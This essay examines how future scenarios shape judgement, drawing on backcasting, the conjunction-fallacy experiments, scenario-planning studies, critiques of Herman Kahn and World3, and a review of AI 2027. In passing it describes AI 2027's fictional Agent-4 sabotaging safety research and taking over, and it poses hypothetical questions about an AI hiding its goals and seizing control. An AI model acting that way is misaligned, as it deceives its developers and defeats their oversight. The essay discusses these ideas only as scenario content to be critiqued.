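In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, published *AI Pathways*, which presents two scenarios for 2035. In "Tool AI", controllable systems with limited ability to act alone provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The other scenario is "d/acc", which stands for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration of technology. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviews with experts and several rounds of comments. Aguirre, who was also involved in the 2022 contest, contributed to the Tool AI scenario.

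In the d/acc scenario, communities have their own solar panels and batteries, which earn money from the electricity grid and supply power when it fails. Local farms in shipping containers add to the food supply. Scientists divide their careers between universities, prediction markets, open projects and business.

A reader who commented on Foresight's announcement thought that batteries were far too expensive to store several days of electricity, that farms under artificial light would waste energy, and that most scientists would prefer to specialise. A short calculation, like the one Lovins did for alcohol, supports the point about farms. A person eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day, or 2.3 kilowatt-hours. Even if a container farm turned a generous 2 per cent of its electricity into food energy, it would need about 115 kilowatt-hours a day to feed one person, roughly four times what an average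 American home uses. Petrini and Erkers wanted the farms only as a supplement, but supplying even a tenth of everybody's diet would take a great deal of electricity.

The Foresight Institute also worked with Metaculus, the forecasting website, to turn milestones from the scenarios into questions, which stay open for forecasts until 2030. The scenarios can then describe what people might want, while forecasters separately estimate whether it is happening. The questions can't cover the last five years before 2035, but they are a considerable improvement on an optimistic scenario with no probabilities.

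Foresight's Existential Hope programme followed this with a contest for worlds set in 2035, which closed in June 2026. Its *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* offered $10,000 in prizes and a free 90-minute course. One of the four criteria was that a reader "could trace a path" from the present to the imagined world, but the published rules asked for answers to open-ended questions and for pictures or other media, not a yearly timeline. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* announced a much larger contest, worth $3.5 million, for hopeful three-minute films, which leave even less room to describe the years in between.

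### What the contest left out of backcasting

The 2022 contest kept the wanted end point and dated steps of a backcast but dropped most of the features that make a backcast a test. Like Robinson, the organisers did not require the future to be likely, and they stated that worldbuilding "is not prediction".

Entrants supplied one data point for each year, but it could be about income in one year and life expectancy in the next, so the figures did not have to be consistent with each other. An entrant could give everybody a robot doctor without working out how many chips and power stations the robots would need. If the organisers had asked for the same three quantities every year, such as computing power, electricity and income per head, judges could have spotted a world that used more electricity than it produced.

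The contest also did not let entrants conclude that the wanted future was unreachable. A backcast can reach that conclusion, as it might for the town's bridge, but an entrant who concluded that nobody could have safe AGI by 2040 without a major war would have broken the rules. The judges could reject implausible paths, but could not learn from the entries that no plausible path existed.

One remedy is to work both backward and forward. Hines and his colleagues worked backward from scenarios for 2090, first to 2060 and then to 2035. They then forecast forward from 2035 to 2060 and compared the two versions of 2060 for plausibility. For Core Central, a second team that didn't know the ending could forecast forward from the real AI companies and governments of 2022, to test whether its forecast came anywhere near a single shared system.

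### How the hardest step can disappear

Aguirre argued that a society, like a person, does better with goals. He granted that imagining disasters helps people prevent them, but said a parent who thought only about dangers to a child would miss the child's opportunities. Yelizarova added that good futures are harder to imagine than bad ones, because describing a good future in detail means proposing answers to the world's most pressing problems.

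Lovins's article gives some support to this. Lovins later wrote that by 1976 people had begun to see the problems with the hard path, but "policy imagination was stuck" because nobody had set out a coherent alternative. Readers who disagreed with his numbers could still learn from the article that there was a choice to make.

For AI, the premises already include the outcome people most worry they won't achieve. By 2045, AGI has existed for years without causing a catastrophe. Aguirre recognised the tension between such a powerful technology and such a stable world, and said that explaining how people had kept control of AGI was "part of the job" for entrants. But the rules guaranteed a bright future even if the explanation was weak. The format also left little room for it. The two stories about daily life could run to 2,000 words together, while an answer about keeping AGI under control was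 limited to 250, apart from whatever the timeline added.

A collection of such worlds can also give a false impression of how likely a good outcome is. If only one in ten real paths to AGI would end well, all 144 entries would still end well. *AI 2027* also works towards a partly chosen outcome in its slowdown ending, but it is more open about the odds because it says how much luck that ending needs.

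*AI in 2035* does very little working back. It offers a humane future as an alternative to stories of extinction and mass unemployment, on the principle that people cannot create what they cannot imagine, but it leaves for later the question of what has to happen, and when. Lovins would have had little to publish if he had stopped there, since hardly anyone in 1976 objected to clean and cheap energy itself, only to his claim that the country could get there.

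## The 1982 Poland forecast and the effect of detail on judgement

Lovins's dated steps made his energy future easier to check, but such steps can also make a future seem more likely than it is. In 1982 two psychologists measured this effect in professional forecasters.

### A break in relations, with and without Poland

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of events in 1983. Most were professional analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) explain in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that one group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely that year. The other group judged how likely it was that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension would happen that year.

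Each forecaster picked one of nine answers, from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more. The same forecasters also judged the probability of a fall in oil consumption, again with and without a stated cause. A few months earlier, 245 students in British Columbia had done the same for a flood.

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
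| Break in US-Soviet relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

(The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers cannot dominate.)

In each case the longer story seemed more likely, and for Poland it seemed more than three times as likely. That is impossible. Relations can break down either with an invasion or without one, so

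P(break) = P(invasion and break) + P(break without invasion)

The last term cannot be negative, so a break, with or without an invasion, must be at least as probable as an invasion and a break together. In 10,000 possible versions of 1983, relations would break down in 14 by the first estimate. By the second, they would break down after or alongside an invasion in 47, but those 47 would have to be among the 14.

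Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy, which means judging a combination of events more probable than one of them alone. But no forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, because each saw only one version of the question. The people who judged the break alone may not have thought of Poland. If so, 0.14 per cent was too low, and the longer version helped by reminding people of a real danger. The experiment shows that the two estimates are inconsistent, but not which was wrong. Neither event happened in 1983, but that tells us almost nothing about probabilities this small.

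Reading more scenarios would have helped the forecasters if they had overlooked Poland, but would have made their judgement worse if the mention of an invasion had made them credulous.

### When people see both versions

Other experiments show that people also make the error when they judge both events together. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. About two thirds gave a higher figure for the older men with heart attacks than for all the men with heart attacks. Small changes to the question greatly changed how many people made the error.

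| How the students had to answer | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, after estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| As a number out of 100 men | 25% |
| As a number out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Collins reviews a long dispute about results like these in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people work with frequencies instead of probabilities. In the health survey, the error shrank a great deal but did not disappear. Frequencies are also less natural for an event that can happen only once, such as a break between two particular governments in a given year.

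Scenario writers could still use this by asking readers in how many of 100 possible futures an AI system hides its goals, and then in how many of those it also gains control of a government. The published text of *AI 2027* presents the whole story without any such questions.

Tversky and Kahneman chose their problems to produce errors, so their percentages do not show how often people make such errors in ordinary life. But they thought questions that showed each person only one version were closer to ordinary life. Someone reading a scenario seldom has a shorter version to compare it with.

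### Why a cause makes an event more believable

People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely the two are together. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of an invasion and a 20 per cent chance that it would end diplomatic relations if it happened. The chance of both is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4 per cent. But the forecaster thinks of the 20 per cent first, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this raises the final estimate.

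Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. They gave 171 students a description of a businessman who had a conviction for smuggling and was under investigation again, and asked them to rank the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent of the students ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the conclusion was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 per cent did.

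In their experiments, an added motive or cause tended to raise the estimate when it explained the event well, seemed fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to people unprompted. The effect may have been smaller for oil because people asked about a large fall in consumption probably think of high prices anyway.

A good plot often meets all three conditions. In *AI 2027*, for example, a noise test suggests that Agent-4 has been sabotaging safety research. Few readers would have thought of that themselves. The detail is clever and possibly realistic. Adding it can only make the whole story less probable, but it probably makes a takeover easier to believe.

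The essay *Burdensome Details* mocks a futurist who predicts an arms race with China, asking, "Where did that specific detail come from?" The sources of the details in *AI 2027* vary a good deal. The growth in computing power comes from a published calculation. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that Vice President Vance's victory in the 2028 election was the team's best guess after asking people in Washington, and that they were not at all confident Vance would even run. The story's wording does not show that the first detail has much better support than the second.

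Forecasters still have reason to include details, because a forecast that says almost nothing is useless even if it is very likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6 to 9 per cent inflation may be more valuable than one of 3 to 12 per cent, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Readers go wrong when they take the extra information as a sign that the forecast is more likely to come true.

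They had a mixed view of scenarios for much the same reason. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help set limits on its probability, but could be highly misleading as the main way of estimating that probability. A plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps also makes a better story than one that fails in any of a hundred unlikely ways, even if success and failure are equally probable. *AI 2027* has this weakness, because a factory fire, a financial crisis or a failed training run might each be too unlikely to include, but together they could easily delay OpenBrain by years.

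### Do more scenarios help?

Planners often recommend writing several scenarios so that nobody becomes too attached to one. The experiments give this advice only patchy support.

The most favourable result comes from the management scholar Schoemaker, who reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market shares after using scenarios. He suggested that scenarios use the conjunction fallacy to counteract people's tendency to give ranges that are too narrow, because a vivid story can persuade them that an extreme outcome is worth including. But Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, note that he had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges simply because they were asked to think again.

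Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group and found nearly the opposite. Their 186 participants read one scenario, two or none, then forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. The number and type of scenarios did affect how uncertain people were when they forecast in ranges. Part of the disagreement with Schoemaker may therefore come from measuring different things, since a person can feel surer of a forecast and still give a wide range.

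Reading opposite scenarios may even worsen people's judgement. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people who judged the implications of one scenario made more extreme forecasts, and felt more confident in them, when they had also seen a scenario pointing the other way. The two endings of *AI 2027* are sharply opposed, but nobody seems to have tested whether reading the slowdown ending makes the race ending look worse, or makes readers more confident about what would follow from the race ending.

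Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, could measure the accuracy of forecasts because they created the sales data themselves. They showed 68 business students twenty weeks of sales figures for phones and tablets. The sales varied at random around 125 units a week, so 125 was always the best forecast for week 21.

| What the students saw | Average distance from 125 |
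|---|---|
| Sales figures only | 16.9 units |
| Figures and two mildly contrasting scenarios | 24.3 units |
| Figures and two strongly contrasting scenarios | 23.4 units |

The scenarios made the forecasts roughly 40 per cent less accurate and did not reduce overconfidence. Goodwin and colleagues think the students favoured whichever scenario agreed with the latest sales figure. If sales had just risen by chance, for example, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain the rise, and the students ignored the pessimistic one. Readers of AI scenarios might well react in the same way to an impressive or disappointing new model, although forecasting the next decade of AI is very different from forecasting next week's phone sales.

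Phadnis and colleagues tested experienced people on real decisions. Transport executives, planners and other experts attended day-long workshops to advise American agencies on which roads, railways and ports to build over thirty years. At a workshop for an ocean port, the experts changed about 70 per cent of their judgements after seeing several scenarios. Some became more confident and others less, and their average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

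Each expert spent the morning on just one scenario before seeing the others. If an investment looked useful in that scenario, 63 per cent of the judgements that changed became more favourable to it. If it looked wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so being given a particular scenario was no evidence that it was likely. Some experts may have learned something real about what a port or a railway could be good for. Still, if a morning spent on a randomly assigned scenario can shift the advice of experienced planners, a widely read scenario presented without alternatives could presumably influence policymakers in the same way.

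The experts who started out certain changed their minds about half as often as the average. Scenarios may therefore have the least effect on the people who most need to question their assumptions.

The most encouraging result came from a workshop at a federal agency. After experts saw several scenarios, the share of their recommendations that committed money to specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and more of them kept some flexibility. This study had no control group either, but it suggests that a set of scenarios can lead to more cautious plans.

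Describing more possibilities can also inflate their total probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that when political experts worked through many possible futures for a country, their probabilities could add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose the ferry town's planner puts the chance of no bridge by 2036 at 70 per cent. She then imagines a state grant, a toll company or a local tax paying for the bridge, and finds each believable enough to give it 20 per cent. Only one of these four things can happen, but her probabilities add up to 130 per cent. Anyone who reads the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings one at a time could easily make the same mistake. People who write their probabilities down can correct it by making them add up to 100 per cent, but those who don't write them down can't.

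### Ten steps at 80 per cent

Suppose a story about AI has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A reader could accept that each step is likely and still be wrong to expect the ending to come about in that way.

Kokotajlo accepts this. When asked in an interview with jasmi.news about multiplying the probabilities of the scenario's claims, he said that the chance of "literally this scenario" was extremely small and that every added claim made it smaller. He still expected real events to resemble the story in many ways.

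The 11 per cent is not the probability of the ending, because other routes may lead to it. If the ten steps are enough to bring it about, then

P(ending) = P(story) + P(story fails) × P(ending anyway)

If the ending has a 40 per cent chance of happening even when the story fails somewhere, its overall probability is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.4, or about 46 per cent. If that chance is 5 per cent, the overall probability is about 15 per cent. Most of the disagreement between a worried reader and a relaxed one could come from different estimates of that chance, which a single story does not give.

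Many events in *AI 2027* could go differently without preventing an AI takeover. The Chinese government might never steal Agent-2, or the vote might be 7-3 instead of 6-4. But a takeover like Agent-4's requires an AI that has goals its developers did not intend and the ability to act on them. Multiplying probabilities makes sense for steps like these, which every route to such a takeover shares. Shell's planners multiplied the chances of large oil finds in four regions because their scenario of plentiful oil required finds in all four.

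Sceptics can also misuse multiplication. Suppose someone looks at ten steps separately, gives each a 50 per cent chance, and multiplies them to get about 0.1 per cent. The result is right only if the steps are independent. But suppose all ten depend on whether AI can greatly speed up its own development, which is itself a 50 per cent chance. If it can, each step is 90 per cent likely, and if it can't, each is 10 per cent likely. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance when considered alone, but the chance of all ten is

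0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 17 per cent

That is nearly 180 times the sceptic's figure. Avoiding this mistake requires seriously imagining that the earlier steps have happened before judging how likely each new step is.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also mislead if each estimate is slightly too cautious. Twenty steps that are each 99 per cent likely have an 82 per cent chance of all happening. Someone who dislikes claiming near-certainty might put each at 90 per cent, and the result falls to 12 per cent. Splitting the steps into smaller ones makes the error worse, because each new step is another chance to be slightly too cautious. Both a believable story and a long multiplication therefore need an independent check, such as how often similar things have happened before.

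### The defence: concrete stories expose vague plans

The AI Futures Project argues that abstract proposals have faults too, and that a detailed story can expose them. Its "scenario scrutiny" method tests whether a policy works in a plausible story. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone is ignoring an obvious opportunity to get what they want.

The proposal to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI sounds reasonable because people found new work after earlier waves of automation. A writer who turns it into a story has to specify what the new jobs are, whether there are enough of them, and how long AI takes to learn those too. Similarly, a writer whose story includes a plan to beat China to advanced AI has to specify what the United States does with its lead.

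The project also found a gap in its own plan while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. Much of the technology needed to verify such an agreement did not yet exist. The team added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and the discovery changed which policies they thought most urgent in the real world.

Kokotajlo's favourite example came from the war games for *AI 2027*. Players proposed using very capable AI to build reliable lie detectors, so that two governments could ask each other's leaders whether they were breaking a treaty. In the same game, the president started testing his own people for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team had not been thinking about lie detectors before.

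These examples are a good answer to the objection based on the conjunction fallacy, because even an unlikely story can reveal a gap in a plan. A treaty that needs inspections nobody can carry out has a problem whether the story has a 10 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of coming true. Kahn and Wiener made a similar case for unlikely scenarios, but the AI Futures Project is more specific about the mistakes people can find with a story.

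Deciding how much a gap matters, however, again requires judging probability. The project considers laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, such laws would do little to help OpenBrain decide what to do about Agent-4 with a Chinese rival two months behind. In a story about criminals misusing AI, the companies and the courts would still exist afterwards, so the same laws might work well. The project grants this and says that people can then argue about which story is more plausible. That is fair, but an author can still make almost any policy look useless by choosing the right story.

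The project acknowledges other drawbacks. A story does not show which parts its author is sure of, and it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Writing a story can also make its author more confident while he is still confused about parts he has glossed over. The project says the biggest danger may be relying too much on one scenario. It recommends outside reviewers, more scenarios with different starting points, and policies that would also work in other futures.

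Of these remedies, the experiments best support choosing policies that work in several futures, since the federal agency's experts did move towards flexible plans. More scenarios may not make people less confident on average, and good scenarios are hard to get. Kokotajlo said the contest for alternatives to *AI 2027* drew about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality.

Some readers came away with more confidence than the authors had. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's post, one reader thought the team had told everyone that there was a year left, or maybe two. A reply, apparently from Kokotajlo, called this uncharitable because the authors had given a range of dates and their median years were later than 2027. But the title alone could have caused the misunderstanding, so the comment is weak evidence about the effect of detail.

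The project could measure that effect on its own readers by repeating the Istanbul design. It could ask half of a group of readers how likely AI is to take control from humans by 2035, and the other half how likely an AI is to secretly sabotage safety research, design its successor to serve it and then take control by 2035. If the second half gave higher probabilities, they would be making the same error as the forecasters in 1982, and the difference between the halves would show roughly how large it was.

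## Objections to the Hudson Institute, applied to AI scenarios

Experiments like the one in Istanbul measure how a story affects its readers. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, critics of Kahn's general futurism were more interested in how the writers had reached their conclusions, what they took for granted, and who paid them.

### What Kahn's reviewers objected to

In September 1968 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books discussed the Daedalus papers, including Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations. The reviewer found such specific predictions "rarely interesting because we cannot see the logic behind the predicted event". Another contributor, Ithiel de Sola Pool, had written in 1965 that the fighting in Vietnam would most likely peter out around 1967, and that most observers would call the result an American victory. The reviewer thought this forecast was just a bad joke without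 the reasoning behind it. The reviewer accepted that Kahn and Wiener might be right about human hibernation, but thought their list could only amuse because they had not explained how they chose the items.

The reviewer made an exception for their projections of population and GNP. Their best estimate for American GNP proved much too high, but because they had shown their reasoning, later readers could see which growth rate was wrong.

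The same reviewer complained that the contributors hardly mentioned capitalism. They treated growth as an obvious benefit and did not ask, for example, who would do unpleasant jobs once most families were rich. They also seemed unsure whether they were predicting the future or campaigning for one. About three quarters of them were natural or social scientists, and the group had no artists, politicians, soldiers, businessmen or students.

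In *Thinking about the future*, Buchan (1972), a professor of international relations at Oxford, reviewed *Things to Come*, which Kahn wrote with Barry Bruce-Briggs. He called it a mixture of "real insight and real nonsense". Kahn and Bruce-Briggs expected both superpowers to emphasise missile defence more, but by the time Buchan wrote, the superpowers had signed a treaty restricting it. He also objected that the book discussed politics, economics and technology separately, without analysing how they affected one another. He noticed, a year before the oil crisis, that it said very little about access to energy.

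Buchan's own judgements were not always better. He thought a Scottish or Welsh revolt against England's poor economic performance was impossible, because both countries lived on English subsidies. Two years later, the Scottish National Party won about 30 per cent of the Scottish vote.

Others accused forecasters of treating trends as inevitable. Andersson describes how the political scientist Ossip Flechtheim, who had coined the word "futurology", considered forecasting deeply conservative because it kept projecting the destructive trends of the present. Researchers at the Hudson Institute at least knew of this danger. The institute's *Danger Invites Rescue* sorts variables by how predictable they are and allows extrapolation only for some of them, and only "in the absence of great perturbations". At Tufts, Kahn apparently conceded that nobody yet did long-range studies well enough to rely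 on their guidance.

Time reported that Hudson's clients included the US Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense, and Buchan said the institute depended largely on big business. These ties are reasonable grounds for suspecting that clients influenced Hudson's conclusions, but they are weak evidence that they did, since neither Time nor Buchan gave an example of a client changing one.

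### How World3 produced its collapses

Kahn's longest quarrel was with *The Limits to Growth*, which Dennis Meadows and his colleagues at MIT published in 1972. The New York Review of Books later described their sponsor, the Club of Rome, as a group of "businessmen and scientists", so business backing evidently did not always lead to a report in favour of growth.

*The Limits to Growth* explains a computer model, World3, which starts with the world of 1900 and calculates population, industry, food, resources and pollution until 2100. Births add to the population and deaths reduce it, while investment adds to industrial capital and wear reduces it. The results then change the rates for the following years. If population grows faster than food production, for instance, there is less food per person and the death rate rises.

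The most important loop in the standard run, which assumes no great change in how the world works, concerns resources. As mines run down, companies need more capital to extract the same amount. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, people consume 60, and replacing worn-out machines takes 20. If extraction takes 5, 15 are left for growth. If extraction takes 25, the economy falls 5 short of replacing its machines, and industry starts to shrink. In World3, farming and services then shrink too, because they depend on industry.

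The team had little data for many of these links. It assumed, for example, that ten times as much pollution would barely affect life expectancy and that a hundred times as much would greatly reduce it. It tried other curves, found that they did not substantially change the overall pattern, and kept its original guess.

Meadows and his colleagues then tested whether technology could prevent the collapse.

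| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run, with 250 years of resources at the 1970 rate of use | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also, recycling cuts the need for new resources to a quarter | Pollution |
| Also, pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter | Food shortage |
| Also, land yields double | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
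| Both higher yields and perfect birth control | Food, resource and pollution crises together |

A short calculation shows why doubling the resources helps so little. If use grows at a rate *g*, a supply that would last *S* years at today's rate lasts

ln(1 + *gS*) ÷ *g* years

A supply that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use lasts 60 if use grows by 4 per cent a year, and a 500-year supply lasts 76. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter offsets only two doublings of output, or about 35 years of growth at that rate. The gain is temporary because the improvement happens once while growth continues. If pollution per unit fell by 4 per cent every year, total pollution would not rise. The model's pessimism therefore depends heavily on treating most new technology as a one-time improvement.

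*The Limits to Growth* states that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", but it also confidently forecasts that, without a major change in the system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Kahn and Wiener had been just as inconsistent about whether they were making predictions.

### Kahn's answer

Kahn, William Brown and Leon Martel replied in *The Next 200 Years* (1976). They agreed that growth would end but expected people to slow it down before the earth's limits forced it to slow. According to a favourable review in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, they thought the end of growth would be "more a matter of desire than necessity".

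In *Introduction to World Economic Development* (1979), Kahn estimated that the earth could support ten times as many people and one or two hundred times as much output. He expected population to level off at only two or three times its existing size, and output at twenty or thirty times. Output growth on that scale over two centuries would average about 1.6 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, the rate of the 1950s and 1960s, output would grow more than 17,000-fold in the same period. So Kahn also expected exponential growth to end, and the two sides disagreed mainly about what would stop it.

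| | *The Limits to Growth* | *The Next 200 Years* |
|---|---|---|
| What ends growth | Shortages or pollution, after long delays | Changing wishes, before serious shortages |
| Scarce materials | Extraction takes more and more capital | Technology and markets provide substitutes |
| Birth rates | Fall with industrialisation, but slowly | Fall as people become richer |
| Rich and poor countries | One world average | Rich countries help pull poor ones up |

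In each case the assumptions nearly determine the result. Growth will usually overshoot in a model where it continues until it meets a fixed limit, but it will not in a story where people stop wanting more before they reach the limit.

In *Limits to the Growth Debate*, Gordon (1976) criticised both. He wrote that Meadows's team had used poor data on resources and ignored prices, which make people use less of whatever becomes scarce. He quoted his colleagues Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, who warned on the day the study was launched that its results were very sensitive to uncertain assumptions. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) reports that the team had to tune some sensitive parameters to get its published results. In *The Limits to Capitalist Growth*, the left-wing magazine Science for the People described how the team had revised the model's structure until it roughly matched history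 from 1900 to 1970. The match is therefore weak evidence about the next hundred years.

Gordon thought Kahn was right about minerals but hedged too much. Kahn expected world population to settle at 15 billion, "give or take a factor of two", which allows anything from 7.5 to 30 billion. Gordon replied that the difference between those figures would matter enormously for human dignity and peace. He also doubted that South Asia would grow rich enough for its birth rates to fall in time. Kahn did better on this point, since Indian incomes have risen several times over and Indian women now have about two children each.

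The argument about World3 continues. According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), critics say that nobody can validate so many parameters, while supporters reply that most runs lead to collapse whatever the assumptions. The reply is weaker than it sounds, because all the runs share the same structure and so are not independent evidence.

### Japan's growth, carried forward

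*The Emerging Japanese Superstate* is the clearest case of Kahn extending a trend too far. He had come "very close to a belief" that the Japanese had found a way to grow faster than anyone else was likely to, and he thought this might well give them the world's largest GNP around the turn of the century (quoted in NZPA-Reuter, *Japan foreseen as No. 1 Power*, 1970).

Japan's GNP in 1970 was about a fifth of America's at current exchange rates. If the American economy grows by 3.5 per cent a year and prices and exchange rates stay the same, the time Japan needs to catch up depends on its own growth:

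| Japanese growth a year | Years to catch up | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 26 | 1996 |
| 7 per cent | 48 | 2018 |
| 5 per cent | 112 | 2082 |

The forecast therefore depended mostly on Japan continuing to grow by nearly 10 per cent a year. Japan had grown that fast partly by adopting technology that richer countries already had, which gets harder as a country catches up. Growth slowed sharply after 1973.

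Matsusaki (1973), in *Kahn, Hermann, L'Ascension japonaise, Naissance d'un super-État*, pointed out that Kahn had attached conditions to his predictions, and that neither he nor his researchers were specialists on Japan. Kahn had expected the yen to rise in value only after a decade or two, but within about two years the United States had forced Japan to raise it twice. Matsusaki attributed this error to Kahn's concentration on Japanese domestic politics. Buchan found much the same fault in *Things to Come*.

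Kahn was not the only one to overestimate Japan. In *The Economic Growth of Japan*, Abegglen (1970) thought it would be the world's most affluent nation by the end of the century if present trends continued. As late as 1995, a new book mentioned in the Los Angeles Times had a subtitle claiming that Japan was still on track to overtake the United States by 2000. The error was common, so consulting a wider circle of experts might not have prevented it.

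When the mood in Japan changed, Kahn and Thomas Pepper blamed opponents of growth for sapping the country's will, according to Kirkus Reviews (1979). A forecaster who explains a disappointment this way can keep his original theory.

### Can readers see the reasoning in AI 2027?

The 1968 complaint applies only partly to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published their calculations on computing power, timelines and takeoff, so titotal could find errors in them. World3's critics could likewise dispute a particular assumption, whereas Kahn's readers often had only a conclusion and a list of qualifications.

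AI 2027's supplements explain why AI research is fifty times as fast in September 2027, but not the politics, such as why a committee votes 6–4 a month later or why the President turns down a Chinese offer. The authors published no record of what their tabletop exercises changed in the scenario, so readers have to take these decisions on trust, much as de Sola Pool's readers did.

Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, made a related criticism on X in April 2025. She thought the story's specificity obscured the research and assumptions behind it. Her criticism is fair when applied to the main text, which most people read without the supplements, but less fair when applied to the whole work.

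### Two great powers and a few companies

Flechtheim, who worked in divided Berlin, wanted to free the future from both Cold War blocs. *AI 2027* again centres on two powers. Inference Magazine's reviewer doubted that a President would try for outright victory, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a short lead matters much.

This objection also holds in part. American and Chinese companies make the leading models, so the commercial rivalry is real. But the national race in the story depends partly on Beijing merging its companies' AI projects, and the team found no sign of that when it checked in August 2026.

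The team's second scenario, which has three strong American companies, could have changed more. In it, other governments matter mainly as customers for a runaway AI. A scenario in which Washington and Beijing agree on limits in 2026 would test the assumption better.

A more serious problem is how few groups shape events in *AI 2027*. Company leaders, officials, researchers and AI systems make nearly all the decisions. European and Indian leaders hold summits and demand a pause, without effect, and the public appears mostly in protests and approval ratings. Workers, courts and the hospitals or firms that would have to adopt AI play almost no part. Mankind 2000 complained in 1968 that only rich countries had a future of their own, and *AI 2027* doesn't give one to most rich countries either.

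Kokotajlo and his co-authors could reply that they gave few people a say on purpose. They warn that a handful of people may end up controlling the most powerful AI, and a story in which everyone had a say would hide that danger. But a reader can't tell whether other groups lose because they would be powerless or because nobody wrote a plan for them. Intelligence Rising has the same problem, since it usually has teams only for two governments and two companies.

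AI 2027 offered prizes for alternative scenarios but received few good ones. Kahn's opponents also found it hard to include a wider range of people. Andersson notes that the World Futures Studies Federation, which grew out of Mankind 2000, mainly reflected the outlook of European and American intellectuals. Inviting other people is therefore not enough, and the objection about absent groups holds.

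### Money and friends

As a charge about clients, the objection to Hudson fails against *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit that relies on donations and grants, and no AI company or ministry commissioned the scenario. Kokotajlo also has some evidence of independence. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep his shares.)

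Donors can still influence research without asking for anything. People who fund research on the dangers of AI presumably find those dangers plausible, and a group that concluded there was little to worry about might struggle to raise more money. This is only a possible bias. The team has moved its forecasts later as well as earlier, which would be less likely if it only wanted to alarm its donors.

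Social ties are a better reason for caution. Kokotajlo and Lifland based part of their takeoff forecast on a survey of eight friends from the industry. They also commented on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, and their project helped analyse the AI Digest survey. When these sources agree, readers should not count each as separate support.

*Situational Awareness* is more open to the charge about money. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI. That doesn't make his predictions wrong, and investors lose money on bad predictions. But he can profit if other investors believe him, even before anyone knows whether he was right.

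### Does predicting a race encourage one?

According to Andersson, the journalist Robert Jungk wrote after a 1960s conference on prediction at Yale that American forecasters were dangerously close to producing the clash they predicted. Buchan made a similar charge about Kahn's *The Emerging Japanese Superstate*, claiming that it had damaged relations between Japan and the United States because Kahn appeared on television so much that the Japanese took him for an important American. Kahn wrote in 1979 that it was not Hudson's business "to worry excessively about creating self-fulfilling or self-defeating prophecies".

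Huang argued that *AI 2027* made a frightening outcome more likely by making it seem inevitable and saying little about how to prevent it. Kokotajlo replied that the team had worried about this from the beginning. He thought companies were already heading for something like this outcome, and that telling people would do more good than harm. He added that the team was also trying to write positive visions.

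A forecast could encourage a race by making a government think its rival is more likely to race. Suppose the government would rather hold back, but will race if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do so. A scenario that raises its estimate from 35 to 45 per cent would lead it to race, which gives the rival a reason to race too. But in the race ending of AI 2027, almost everyone dies, which makes victory look worthless. A government that believed this might hold back even if it thought its rival was 80 per cent likely to race.

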